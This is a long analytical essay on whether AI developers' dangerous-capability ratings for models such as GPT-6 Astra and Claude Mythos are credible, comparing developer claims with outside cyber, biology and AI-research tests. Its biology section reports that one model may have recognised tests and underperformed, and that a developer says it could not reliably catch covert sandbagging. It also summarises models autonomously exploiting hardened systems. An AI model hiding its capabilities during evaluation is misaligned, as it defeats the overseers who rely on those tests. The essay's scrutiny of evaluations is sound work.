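OpenAI had faced the same accusation in 2019. That February it announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs of English, and held back the full version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, accused the company of hyping its work, spreading fear and making it harder for other scientists to reproduce the results. OpenAI released larger and larger versions over the following months, and the full model in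 November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI lost very little by holding back GPT-2. It wasn't selling the model and had not yet published any framework that would require it to pay for safeguards. The decision also brought it wide press coverage. OpenAI may well have been sincere, but outsiders couldn't have told that from what it gave up.

OpenAI still seeks publicity. On the day of Astra's release, Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that he personally believed it had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can match people across most intellectual work. He ended the briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Transformer reported that OpenAI also called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model".

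These claims support the best reply to the marketing objection, which is that OpenAI didn't need the Critical rating in order to boast, although they also make it easy to suspect that the rating was one more boast. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests how well AI systems solve unfamiliar problems, as saying that Astra was the best model the foundation had ever tested. Praise like that doesn't oblige a company to pause its research or interrupt its customers. The gain from a high rating should therefore include only the attention it brings beyond what benchmark scores would have brought. For Astra, which got plenty of attention for its scores and for Brockman's remarks, that extra amount may have been small.

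The reply is weaker for Mythos. "Too dangerous to release" makes a better headline than any benchmark score, and most readers couldn't try the model and be disappointed. The restriction probably brought Anthropic publicity that it couldn't have got otherwise. It's unclear whether that publicity was worth two months of public sales, and a company that wanted only attention could have lost far fewer sales by withholding the model for two weeks.

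### Which costs would deter a false rating?

A developer's model might be mediocre at hacking but good at other work, such as drafting contracts. If the developer considered rating it Critical in cybersecurity to get attention, which of the drawbacks above would deter the developer?

Limits on advanced cyber features wouldn't be a credible signal that a model is dangerous. If the model is weak at hacking, few customers would have paid for those features, so its developer loses almost nothing by locking them away, while the developer of a truly dangerous model gives up something valuable. This is the reverse of Spence's model of education as a signal, in which education is easier for the better worker. Outsiders who conclude that a restricted feature must be powerful are relying on the sacrifice that is easiest to fake.

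Donations and free credits wouldn't deter the developer either, since it could treat them as part of its advertising budget. Internal pauses and extra security are expensive if they really happen, but outsiders can't check whether they do. A developer willing to publish a false rating might also announce a pause and quietly carry on working.

Monitoring, an installment cost in CSET's terms, is a better deterrent as long as it continues. However, OpenAI has other reasons to monitor its agents after what they did to Hugging Face, so not all of the expense is due to the rating.

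Delays and interruptions across the whole product would hurt the developer most. A customer who wants a contract drafted will be annoyed if the model arrives a month late or stops halfway through the job, regardless of whether it can hack. The developer therefore loses sales whether its rating is true or false. Outsiders can see interruptions fairly easily because customers complain about them. Delays are harder to judge because only the company knows when the model would have been ready.

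If the developer with the mediocre hacking model gives it to trusted testers, they will find out that it isn't much good. Apple and Cisco employ people who can recognize a serious security flaw, and they would soon notice if a supposedly dangerous model kept failing to find any. A developer could choose friendlier testers or make them sign confidentiality agreements. But if it gives the model to many capable companies with different interests, the risk of exposure probably deters bluffing more than any of the costs it can list in a blog post.

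### Competition and the stock market

Competition makes it more expensive to delay a release. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic earned more than 80% of one recent quarter's revenue from models less than six months old. If a model earns most of its money in its first six months, a four-week delay uses up about 15% of that time. Customers also have alternatives. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that models anyone can download trail the leading commercial ones by only about four months, and Moonshot, a Chinese company, sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI and Anthropic both cut prices during 2026. A developer in this position has less reason to exaggerate a model's danger and more reason to overlook it.

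A stock market listing is harder to assess, because it affects both what a developer gains from a high rating and what it loses. Investors pay for technical leadership, so a company about to sell shares gains more from looking powerful. But they also worry about anything that might hinder growth. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, an investment research firm, told the Los Angeles Times that the immediate question about misbehaving models was whether Anthropic and its peers could expand as planned.

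Anthropic filed its public prospectus on 26 October 2026. Nearly a third of its 335 pages deal with risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. Jay Ritter, a professor at the University of Florida who studies listings, told CBS that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks, so this may not be a costly confession. Still, an earlier draft gave risks an unusual amount of space, about 80 of 261 pages compared with 38 of 277 for SpaceX, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, to sound as much as possible like a normal company. If he is right, Anthropic's managers don't think that frightening people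 helps sell shares.

Investors also learn little about what safety costs. Hindustan Times notes that Anthropic called its safety work "resource-intensive" in the draft but gave no figure. The company has said separately that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety in a sample week in July.

The timing of the two companies' announcements suggests that a stock market listing may encourage looser safeguards. At the start of September, Anthropic was close to publishing its prospectus and was promising customers fewer interruptions, while OpenAI, which was further from a listing, was warning customers to expect more. Later that month OpenAI held back another model after poor results in safety tests, and it now plans to wait until 2027 to list. This is limited evidence because it covers only two companies in one autumn, and Anthropic's customers had been complaining about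 its safeguards, which could also explain its promise.

Anthropic's new shareholders will have limited power to demand looser safeguards. Anthropic's founders own a company that holds 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the interests of people affected by its conduct against those of its shareholders. But shareholders who dislike the company's caution can sell their shares, which could lower the value of the shares that the founders and employees own.

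A listing also makes it legally riskier to conceal a dangerous capability, at least in principle, because American law allows investors to sue over false or misleading statements in a prospectus. But Anthropic has warned investors that it may make honest mistakes. It says that it may discover a model's abilities only after release and then have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense", as The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports. It also says that it can't guarantee it will correctly identify the capabilities it should restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. These warnings will make it hard for investors to argue that they weren't told of the risk if they lose money because Anthropic rated a dangerous model too low.

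## When outsiders tested the same models, did they agree with the developer?

Two outside organizations have tested the hacking ability that OpenAI rated Critical in GPT-6 Astra. Irregular, a security company that measures what AI models can do in cyberattacks, examined Astra before its release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published its results on 1 December 2026. Both found Astra far more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated one level lower. Whether Astra reaches the Critical threshold is less clear, because neither test measured exactly what the threshold describes.

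### What OpenAI had to show

Under OpenAI's criteria, Astra could qualify as Critical in either of two ways. The first is to find zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working exploits, with nobody helping. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, and an exploit is a working way to attack through a flaw. A hardened system has added protections that make flaws difficult to use. The second is to plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal.

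OpenAI hasn't said which condition Astra met. In its plain-language summary, OpenAI credits the model with exploiting unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems", a description that follows the first condition.

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is the most impressive result OpenAI reports, but also its weakest evidence. OpenAI tested Astra on this public set of 41 known flaws in V8, the component of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The model receives a description of each flaw and the fix for it, and must build a working attack. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest effort setting. OpenAI warns that Astra may have seen the flaws during training, which may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different old one and exploited that instead. Even a perfect score on known flaws wouldn't satisfy the first condition,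 which requires the model to find flaws itself.

OpenAI then put together a set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. By OpenAI's launch figures, Astra scored 39.0% on this set and Sol 11.5%. Much of the drop from 100% may come from the scoring, since ExploitBench gives full marks for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds. If 39% is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and all the flaws are equally hard, five attempts at each would give a score of 92%. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

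The supervised trials come much closer to the threshold. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack widely used, hardened software. They gave it the source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (other instances of the model working on parts of the job). The experts monitored safety and checked the results, but they could not suggest ideas or steer the research.

In the browser trial, Astra took 29 hours to break out of the browser and run commands on the computer underneath. The experts then found that their build lacked some of the protections in the official stable release, which the public uses. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In the operating-system trial, Astra found several unknown flaws and, within 12 hours, turned an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

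OpenAI's two accounts of these trials differ slightly. OpenAI left the weaker browser build out of its 1 September announcement and described the operating-system attack as a combination of several flaws. In the system card two days later, it attributed that attack to a single flaw. The outcome is the same in both accounts, but outsiders have only these summaries to rely on. OpenAI withheld the product names, configurations and methods because some systems might still be vulnerable.

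### What Irregular found

Irregular's main test, FrontierCyber, also uses current, real software and hardware, with no planted flaws or prepared route to the goal. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
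| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system, a common browser and an up-to-date phone. On a separate set of ten long, multi-stage attacks, it succeeded 59% of the time on average, compared with 27% for Sol. Irregular concluded that an attacker using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target.

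That finding seems to contradict OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra, since both ways to reach that rating require success against hardened systems. OpenAI published the finding in its own system card, a few pages after the rating, but did not discuss the apparent contradiction.

Astra failed all seven Elite challenges, but it may still be able to solve some challenges at that level. Irregular sorted the challenges by how difficult it expected them to be, and its expectations were not very accurate for these models. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. If Astra could solve one in five Elite challenges, it would still fail all seven about 21% of the time, assuming the results are independent. If it could solve 39% of them, as it did at the Hard level, it would fail all seven only about 3% of the time, so the Elite challenges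 are probably harder for it than the Hard ones.

### Could OpenAI and Irregular both be right?

OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI used the word for its browser and operating system, while Irregular wrote "fully hardened" without defining it. For its browser test, Irregular switched off the content sandbox, a barrier that contains the damage when an attacker takes over part of the browser. Astra ran its own code inside the browser, but Irregular pointed out that a complete attack would also have to get through the sandbox. OpenAI reports that Astra did get through it, on an official release. If Irregular would count that release as fully hardened, then OpenAI saw Astra do something that Irregular never saw it do.

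The tests may also have used different amounts of machine time. OpenAI let Astra work on one browser for a total of 41 hours. If all 64 subagents worked throughout, they did about 2,600 hours of work, more than a full-time employee does in a year. Irregular's report gives neither a time limit nor a number of agents. Irregular had 226 challenges to run, so it seems unlikely to have used as much machine time on each one, though it may have used more on the hardest.

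OpenAI's staff also gave Astra a little help. After 29 hours, they told it that it had broken the wrong build and asked it to try the right one, but didn't tell it how. This may not strictly count as "without human intervention", though an attacker would also notice that an attack had failed on the real product and could ask the model to try again.

If these differences explain the results, Astra can break some hardened systems when it has enough time and enough agents, and usually fails when it has less. That would be enough to meet OpenAI's threshold, which sets no limit on time or money. Irregular's failures show only that its set-up wasn't good enough. If OpenAI's success happened as OpenAI described it, those failures can't refute it, because a single real success proves that an attack is possible.

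Outsiders can't yet confirm OpenAI's account of the flaws Astra found. OpenAI says it reported them to the organizations that maintain the software, so those organizations should know whether the flaws are real. If they publish fixes and credit OpenAI, everybody else will know too. But a published fix wouldn't show whether Astra worked alone, how long it took, or how many agents it needed. An independent tester would have to repeat the trial to check those details.

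### Are two systems "many"?

One browser and one operating system are not "many" systems in ordinary English. OpenAI could reply that they are a sample. Browsers and operating systems are among the most heavily defended software people use, so a model that can break one of each can probably break others.

The strength of this reply depends on how many targets OpenAI tried. OpenAI writes that its experts supervised "several" long trials on software "including" a browser and an operating system, but it describes only those two. Laplace's rule of succession estimates a success rate from a few tries by adding one to the successes and two to the tries, then dividing. Two successes in two tries would give 75% (3 divided by 4), and two in six would give 38% (3 divided by 8). This is the problem Milgrom left open, in which a buyer doesn't know how many facts the salesman has.

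OpenAI might not need the higher figure, because "many" can mean a large number or a large share. Thousands of hardened systems exist, so a model that could break one in ten of them could break hundreds. Two successes in six tries would be good evidence that a model can break a large number of them, as long as the targets were typical. But if "many" means most hardened systems, neither OpenAI nor Irregular has come close to showing that a model can break that many.

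Irregular's list of unknown flaws covers databases and phones as well as browsers. In another internal test, Astra broke 10 of 22 software components similar to ones that OpenAI uses in its own systems, and Sol broke one. But these are individual components, which OpenAI normally surrounds with more layers of protection, and Irregular did not regard any of the targets that Astra broke as fully hardened.

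OpenAI's precautionary rating of 7 August fairly described evidence like this. The 1 September claim that Astra "meets" the threshold is justified only if "many" is read generously or there is some evidence for the second condition.

### AISI's simulated company

AISI's test is relevant to the second condition. Over five months, the institute built Zero Energy, a simulated computer network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, helped review the design. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether a model could find its own way through a well-designed network with no intentionally planted route.

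AISI told the models to obtain an administrator's credential from the research part of the network and gave them no hints. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed; an unrelated technical fault cut a twelfth short. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 of its runs, but Sol failed every time, as Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A typical run took GPT-6 Astra nearly 43 hours and cost $429.

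The result surprised AISI, which had predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The institute had no obvious reason to support OpenAI's rating.

The models in Zero Energy certainly met one part of OpenAI's condition, since they had only a broad goal. They also seem to have met another by using "novel strategies". AISI saw them form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which no model had done in AISI's earlier simulations. cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian news report, describes this behaviour as support for OpenAI's Critical rating.

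The description "end-to-end" is less accurate, because an error in the network's set-up let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no login details. They therefore skipped the first stage of a real attack, getting in from outside. AISI plans to fix this and to test models starting both inside and outside the network in the next version.

Whether the network was "hardened" is also debatable. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's reservations. The network had automated protection on its computers, but no security team was watching or responding. AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections because they didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most real organizations rely on. AISI also disabled the models' safeguards, so the public couldn't have got the same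 results from the versions on sale.

The missing security team matters more because Astra may have improved a lot at breaking into systems but hardly at all at avoiding notice. In Irregular's short evasion exercises, Astra succeeded 52% of the time and Sol 51%, while Astra was ahead in the other two categories. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating Zero Energy as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization or get past a capable security team.

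The set-up error may have made the exercise easier, but it can't explain why two models succeeded and Sol never did, because Sol faced the same network with the same error and the same protections turned off. OpenAI had rated Sol as High (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026) and the two models that succeeded as Critical, so AISI's test divided the models the same way OpenAI's ratings did.

Astra's 11 successes in 11 attempts show that it is reliable against this network. If its true success rate were below about 76%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time. But all 11 successes were against one network, so they are weak evidence of how many others it could break. The second condition may not require that evidence, since it doesn't include the word "many".

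AISI regards its results as a minimum. Together, they make OpenAI's rating considerably more believable than it was in September. No one has yet shown that Astra could complete the whole attack from outside, against defenders who fight back.

### Did outsiders see progress in GPT-6.2 Astra?

In its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. Critical is OpenAI's highest level, so the rating couldn't show whether the new model was more dangerous than the old one. The tests could show this, but their results conflict.

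OpenAI's own test showed a large improvement. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that, on browser flaws disclosed between June and August, GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code on the target in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. But in September, OpenAI had reported 39.0% for GPT-6 Astra on a test of flaws from the same months. OpenAI may have enlarged the set of flaws or changed the test conditions. The new model's gain is 22 points measured from the lower figure, or 14.5 from the higher one.

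AISI also found progress, but only in speed and cost. Both models solved Zero Energy in every run they finished, so their success rates were the same. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, roughly a third of the other model's time and two-fifths of its cost. Its fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50.

Zvi writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that Irregular's results show no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. The new model again found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems, including one that let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system without permission. But the model solved none of the 15 hardest challenges, and Irregular again saw no successful attack on a fully protected target.

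These findings can all be true. A model may get faster at the problems it can already solve without becoming able to solve harder ones. AISI would then see lower costs, and Irregular would count the same number of solved challenges. OpenAI's test mostly covers flaws that somebody else has already found, so a model could improve on it without getting better at finding new ones.

Irregular has again seen no fully hardened target broken, and this second result deserves more weight than the first. The new test included more than twice as many of the hardest challenges, and a newer model still solved none. If Astra and its successor can break "many" hardened systems, as the first condition requires, we might have expected an outside tester to see them break at least one by now.

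### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic said Mythos Preview was too good at hacking to sell to the public. AISI tested the model on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 7% and 65%. But even occasional success was notable, because no publicly released model had completed the exercise before April, as cursdeguvernare.ro reports.

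AISI therefore confirmed that Mythos could carry out a long attack without help, but it did not confirm everything that Anthropic's decision implied. AISI had planted a route through The Last Ones, so the exercise tested whether a model could follow a chain of weaknesses to the end. It did not test whether a model could find unknown flaws in real software, which was the work Anthropic had in mind for its coalition.

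AISI later found that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was roughly as capable as Mythos. It did slightly better than Mythos on one important test and completed a difficult simulated attack in some attempts. OpenAI then released GPT-5.5, whereas Anthropic had been more cautious with Mythos. Companies with similarly capable models can therefore make different decisions about selling them, but this doesn't make Anthropic's claim about Mythos false.

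### Biology and AI research

Outsiders can come much closer to repeating a developer's test when it consists of fixed questions. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, wrote the virology questions that OpenAI uses for its biology rating. When SecureBio tested a pre-release version of Astra, the model scored 57.8% on the questions it didn't refuse. OpenAI's own results give a similar score, about 60%, when refusals are left out.

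This is good evidence that OpenAI reported the score honestly. It is much weaker evidence for the precautionary High rating, because SecureBio checked Astra's answers but did not test whether they would help a novice in a laboratory.

Biology results for GPT-6.2 Astra differed between testers. Zvi reports that the model did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's tests for the High level and slightly better on those for the Critical level. SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. Two leading experts judged the model weak at thinking up threats. But Sequitur Research, another outside tester, found large improvements. Zvi's best guess is that the model detected that it was being tested and underperformed, perhaps not deliberately. OpenAI saw more signs that this model recognizes tests, but that doesn't prove that recognizing them lowered its scores. Or the testers may have measured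 different skills.

Sequitur's finding is more worrying than Irregular's. If Sequitur is right about biology, OpenAI's tests are missing an increase in danger, whereas Irregular's finding on hardened targets, if correct, means OpenAI may have put GPT-6.2 Astra under stricter controls than it needed. The practical effect of missing the increase is small for now, because Astra already has a High rating in biology and the matching safeguards. It would be larger if a later model approached Critical and OpenAI's tests missed that too.

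OpenAI also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a High rating in AI self-improvement, the first for a model it has released to the public. Outsiders would struggle to check the evidence, because one of the tests uses records of OpenAI's own failed experiments and another has the model write fast programs for an OpenAI chip. Zvi doubts that the tests alone give a full picture, but thinks they are good enough when combined with the company's experience of using the model.

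### Confirmed, contradicted or untested

No outside result flatly contradicts a developer's rating, although Irregular's result comes close for one of the two ways a model can reach Critical. The verdicts below are based on the published evidence.

| Developer's claim | Outside evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Astra is much better at hacking than Sol | Irregular and AISI both found a large gap | Confirmed |
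| Astra can break many hardened systems through unknown flaws | Irregular saw no success on fully hardened targets | Unconfirmed, with some evidence against |
| Astra can carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a goal | It beat AISI's network in all 11 completed runs, starting from inside | Largely confirmed, except for entry from outside and active defenders |
| GPT-6.2 Astra is also Critical in cybersecurity | AISI saw faster success, Irregular no improvement | As for Astra |
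| Mythos Preview is exceptionally good at hacking | It finished AISI's 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts | Confirmed for long attacks; AISI's exercise did not test the search for unknown flaws |
| Astra may be High in biology | SecureBio got a similar virology score | Score confirmed, help to novices untested |
| GPT-6.2 Astra is High in AI self-improvement | OpenAI's own tests only | Untested |

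## What does a rating of "not reached" tell us?

When OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, it accepted burdens that outsiders could treat as a reason to believe the rating. It accepted none when it decided that Astra had not reached Critical in biology. If it had decided otherwise, its framework would have required it to halt further development until it had specified suitable safeguards, and OpenAI says it is only beginning to prepare for that level. So far it has started drafting four threat scenarios, held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists, and listed safeguards it might use.

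A rating of "not reached" may well be right, since most models lack most dangerous capabilities. But it is the more convenient rating for a developer whether its model is harmless or dangerous, so the developer's incentives give outsiders no reason to believe it, and they have to look at the tests.

### Failing a test and finding nothing

In June 2026 OpenAI had to decide whether GPT-5.6 Sol had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. It had the model attempt roughly what the threshold describes, finding and exploiting unknown flaws in widely used, hardened software. Sol worked for days at a time on many lines of investigation in parallel, while people supervised and redirected the work. OpenAI reports that Sol found credible leads and sometimes gained partial control of a program's memory, but never produced a complete working attack. Its main weakness was judging which leads deserved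 more effort and how to turn a crash into something an attacker could use.

The evidence for Sol's low rating is unusually strong. OpenAI tried hard to produce the dangerous result itself and could identify where Sol fell short. About ten weeks later, Astra succeeded against similar targets. OpenAI had changed the set-up by then, but Astra's success shows that a sufficiently capable model can pass this kind of trial, so Sol's failure was informative.

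In biology, OpenAI can only use stand-ins for such a trial, and a low score on a stand-in may mean that the model lacks the dangerous capability or that the test doesn't measure it. If an outsider initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has the capability, a low score on a test that would catch nine in ten capable models should lower that to about 2%, but a low score on a test that would catch three in ten should lower it only to about 15%.

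OpenAI acknowledges that its tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do. That is enough to justify a high rating, since a model that has done something once can do it. But tests can't make a low rating certain, because the model may be able to do more than they showed.

### Astra's biology rating

A model is Critical in biology if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering cycle without people. OpenAI used four tests to judge whether Astra had reached that level. In each test, the model predicts the results of laboratory experiments.

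| What the model predicts | Measure | Indicative threshold | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which altered shells of a gene-therapy virus will package properly | Rank correlation (1 is a perfect ordering) | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How mutations change the way a human protein works | Share of variation explained | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Which bat coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.45 |
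| Which mutations arise next as bacterial viruses and plasmids (small rings of DNA) evolve together | Prediction error (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Astra missed all four thresholds, some by a wide margin. For Astra to pass, the threshold would have had to be 40% lower on the coronavirus test, a third lower on the protein test, and only 12% lower on the gene-therapy test. The evolution scores are harder to interpret, but if they are averages in natural logarithms, as is usual for this measure, Astra gave the mutations that really occurred about one twenty-fourth of the probability that a model at the threshold would have given them.

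OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary. It based those for the three newer tests (all but the gene-therapy one) partly on its survey of 14 outside experts. But expert surveys don't guarantee a good test. OpenAI had earlier surveyed 20 experts to help set thresholds for two tests it has now retired.

Those two tests supplied two of the three scores behind OpenAI's verdict that Sol was below Critical in biology. In one, the model had to say which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. OpenAI didn't tell the model that exactly one would. Picking one at random would be right about one time in five, yet Astra scored 0%, which probably reflects its approach to the task more than its knowledge of proteins. OpenAI also found that some interim versions of its models had inferred from a label in the test software that there was a single right answer. In the other test, OpenAI scored the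 model's DNA designs against another program's predictions, without checking them in a laboratory. Sol may still have deserved its rating, but the evidence for it was weaker than it looked in June.

The three new tests use unpublished results from real experiments, so the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. But OpenAI acknowledges that they are still distant proxies for the real danger. The coronavirus test involves only existing viruses with no new mutations, and the viruses in the evolution test infect bacteria, not people.

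All four tests also cover the same step, biological design. OpenAI lists other difficult steps, including coming up with ideas, laboratory work and laboratory automation. Testing just one step can be reasonable, because a project that needs every step fails if any one of them does. In this respect, a low rating is easier to justify than a high one.

But an expert may not need the model's help with that step. A trained virologist could design the protein with specialist software and ask the model only for ideas or for help running the software. Critical explicitly covers helping experts, so a model could conceivably qualify even if it is poor at predicting the results of experiments.

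In June, SecureBio concluded that Sol could substantially help some people, including laboratory scientists with little computing experience, despite important weaknesses in judgement and communication. In September, it reported that the versions of Astra it tested were the first models to generate workable protein designs within the limits of its design task. These findings don't show that Astra has reached Critical, but they make it odd that scores on OpenAI's gene-therapy test haven't improved: GPT-5.5 scored 0.528, Sol 0.529 and Astra 0.528. If a test's scores don't rise when models get better at related work, the test won't give much warning before a model becomes dangerous.

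Astra is probably below Critical in biology, but OpenAI's evidence for that is much weaker than its evidence that Sol was below Critical in cybersecurity.

### AI research

OpenAI also found that Astra had not reached High in AI self-improvement. Its most realistic test uses 41 bugs from the company's own research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41. OpenAI writes that this is below its indicative threshold for High, but doesn't give that threshold in its written discussion.

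The missing number matters because 41 tasks is a small sample. Astra's true success rate on bugs of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 88%. If the threshold lies in that range, another 41 bugs of similar difficulty might have produced the opposite result.

OpenAI's other tests in this area also have limits. In one, the model speeds up the training of a small language model on a single chip. Astra did better than Sol, but OpenAI points out that this doesn't demonstrate an ability to design and run training at the largest scale. That is a reason not to rate Astra High based on this test, but also not to be reassured by it, since it doesn't measure whether Astra has that ability.

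People at OpenAI sometimes sound less cautious than the company's ratings. The Decoder reports that Kathy Shi, an OpenAI researcher, said in a presentation about Sol that "it really feels like the automated researcher is pretty close". Sol had carried out much of the later training of a smaller model from a loosely written instruction. An employee presenting a new product has reason to be enthusiastic, and "close" is consistent with a rating of "not reached". But a low rating applies to only one model, and the developer's next model may be rated higher. In cybersecurity, OpenAI rated Sol below Critical in June and rated Astra Critical in September.

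Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, says that the company's internal measures don't show a sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI. It adds that the model is far from able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers.

This approach avoids the problem of stand-ins, because Anthropic is observing the thing it is worried about. But Anthropic has to estimate how fast its research would have gone without AI, during a period when it was also hiring people and buying computers. And a speed-up can't be sustained until people have used the model for some time, so measurements at release mostly reflect the effects of earlier models.

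Developers therefore have to rely on judgement. Zvi complained in *Claude Opus 5* that, for the previous model in the series, Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were fully saturated and the company was "going on vibes". If a model already gets top marks on the tests, they no longer support a rating of "not reached". The impressions of researchers who use the model every day are some evidence, but outsiders can't examine them.

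### Anthropic's comparison with Mythos

Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) but not with new ones (CB-2). It based the CB-2 judgment on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, which had weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model and did not improve on several of those weaknesses. Anthropic says these weaknesses limit how well Opus 5.5 can stand in for scarce human experts.

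Specific weaknesses are better evidence than a score below a provisional threshold, because other experts can ask whether an attacker could work around them. But the rating of Opus 5.5 is no more reliable than the rating of Mythos 5.1.

Repeated comparisons between models can also hide gradual progress. In July, Anthropic judged Opus 5 comparable to Mythos 5 in AI research and below the threshold. In September, it judged Opus 5.5 to be "at or slightly above" Mythos 5.1, and again below the threshold. Several slight improvements can add up to a large one, which Anthropic could miss unless it also measures each model against the threshold itself. The thresholds have also changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to the AI research and new weapons thresholds since the previous report.

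### How a developer can miss a capability

Poor elicitation is the most common cause of a mistaken low rating. In June, Irregular reported that Sol had solved 19 of the 197 challenges in its FrontierCyber test, or about 10%. In September it reported 34 of 226 for the same model, or 15%. The September set had a different number of challenges and may have been easier on average, or Irregular may have found better ways to run the model. Either way, anyone who took the June figure as the limit of Sol's ability would have been wrong.

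Something similar may have happened in biology. In June, OpenAI said that the model had a machine with a graphics processor, the kind of chip that speeds up machine learning, for the gene-therapy test. In September, it said that the machine had an ordinary processor. If both descriptions are accurate, Astra had weaker equipment than Sol on the test where it came closest to the Critical threshold. That might help explain why it did no better.

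Refusals can also hide a capability, though OpenAI allows for them in most of its biology tests.

Motivated judgement is harder to detect, because each decision may be defensible on its own. OpenAI had good reasons to retire its two older tests, and it says it was working on replacements before it began testing Astra. It doesn't say whether it set the new thresholds before it saw Astra's scores. If it set them afterwards, even conscientious staff who knew what would follow if Astra reached the threshold might have found 0.60 a more natural choice than 0.40.

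A developer that isn't very curious can reach the same result without bending any judgement, because if it runs only its standard tests, it will mostly find the dangers those tests were built for. In *GPT 5.5*, Zvi called OpenAI's system card for that model stingy and "incurious", and thought it revealed relatively little about what was going on.

OpenAI also says that if a model covertly underperformed on purpose, it would probably be unable to catch this reliably.

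### How much the precautions help

Developers can reply that they already allow for this. They leave a safety margin below the dangerous level, test helpful-only models, apply safeguards as a precaution and invite outsiders to test. Some of these measures help much more than others.

A safety margin protects against moderate errors in measurement, but it shrinks as models improve. Astra scored 0.10 higher than Sol on the protein test, and two more gains of that size would take a model to the threshold. On the coronavirus test, Astra gained only 0.02, and reaching the threshold would take 15 more gains like it. OpenAI released the two models about ten weeks apart, so the margin on the protein test could disappear within months, though two models are a poor basis for a forecast.

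Testing a helpful-only model is a fairly good way to keep refusals from lowering the scores. On the coronavirus test, Astra's helpful-only version scored 0.45 and the ordinary one 0.42, which closed about a tenth of the ordinary version's gap to the threshold. On the evolution test, the helpful-only version closed about a seventh of the gap, and on the protein test it did worse than the ordinary one. Trained caution therefore doesn't explain why Astra fell short on these three tests. But using a helpful-only model doesn't fix a test that is a poor stand-in for the dangerous capability, or a badly chosen threshold.

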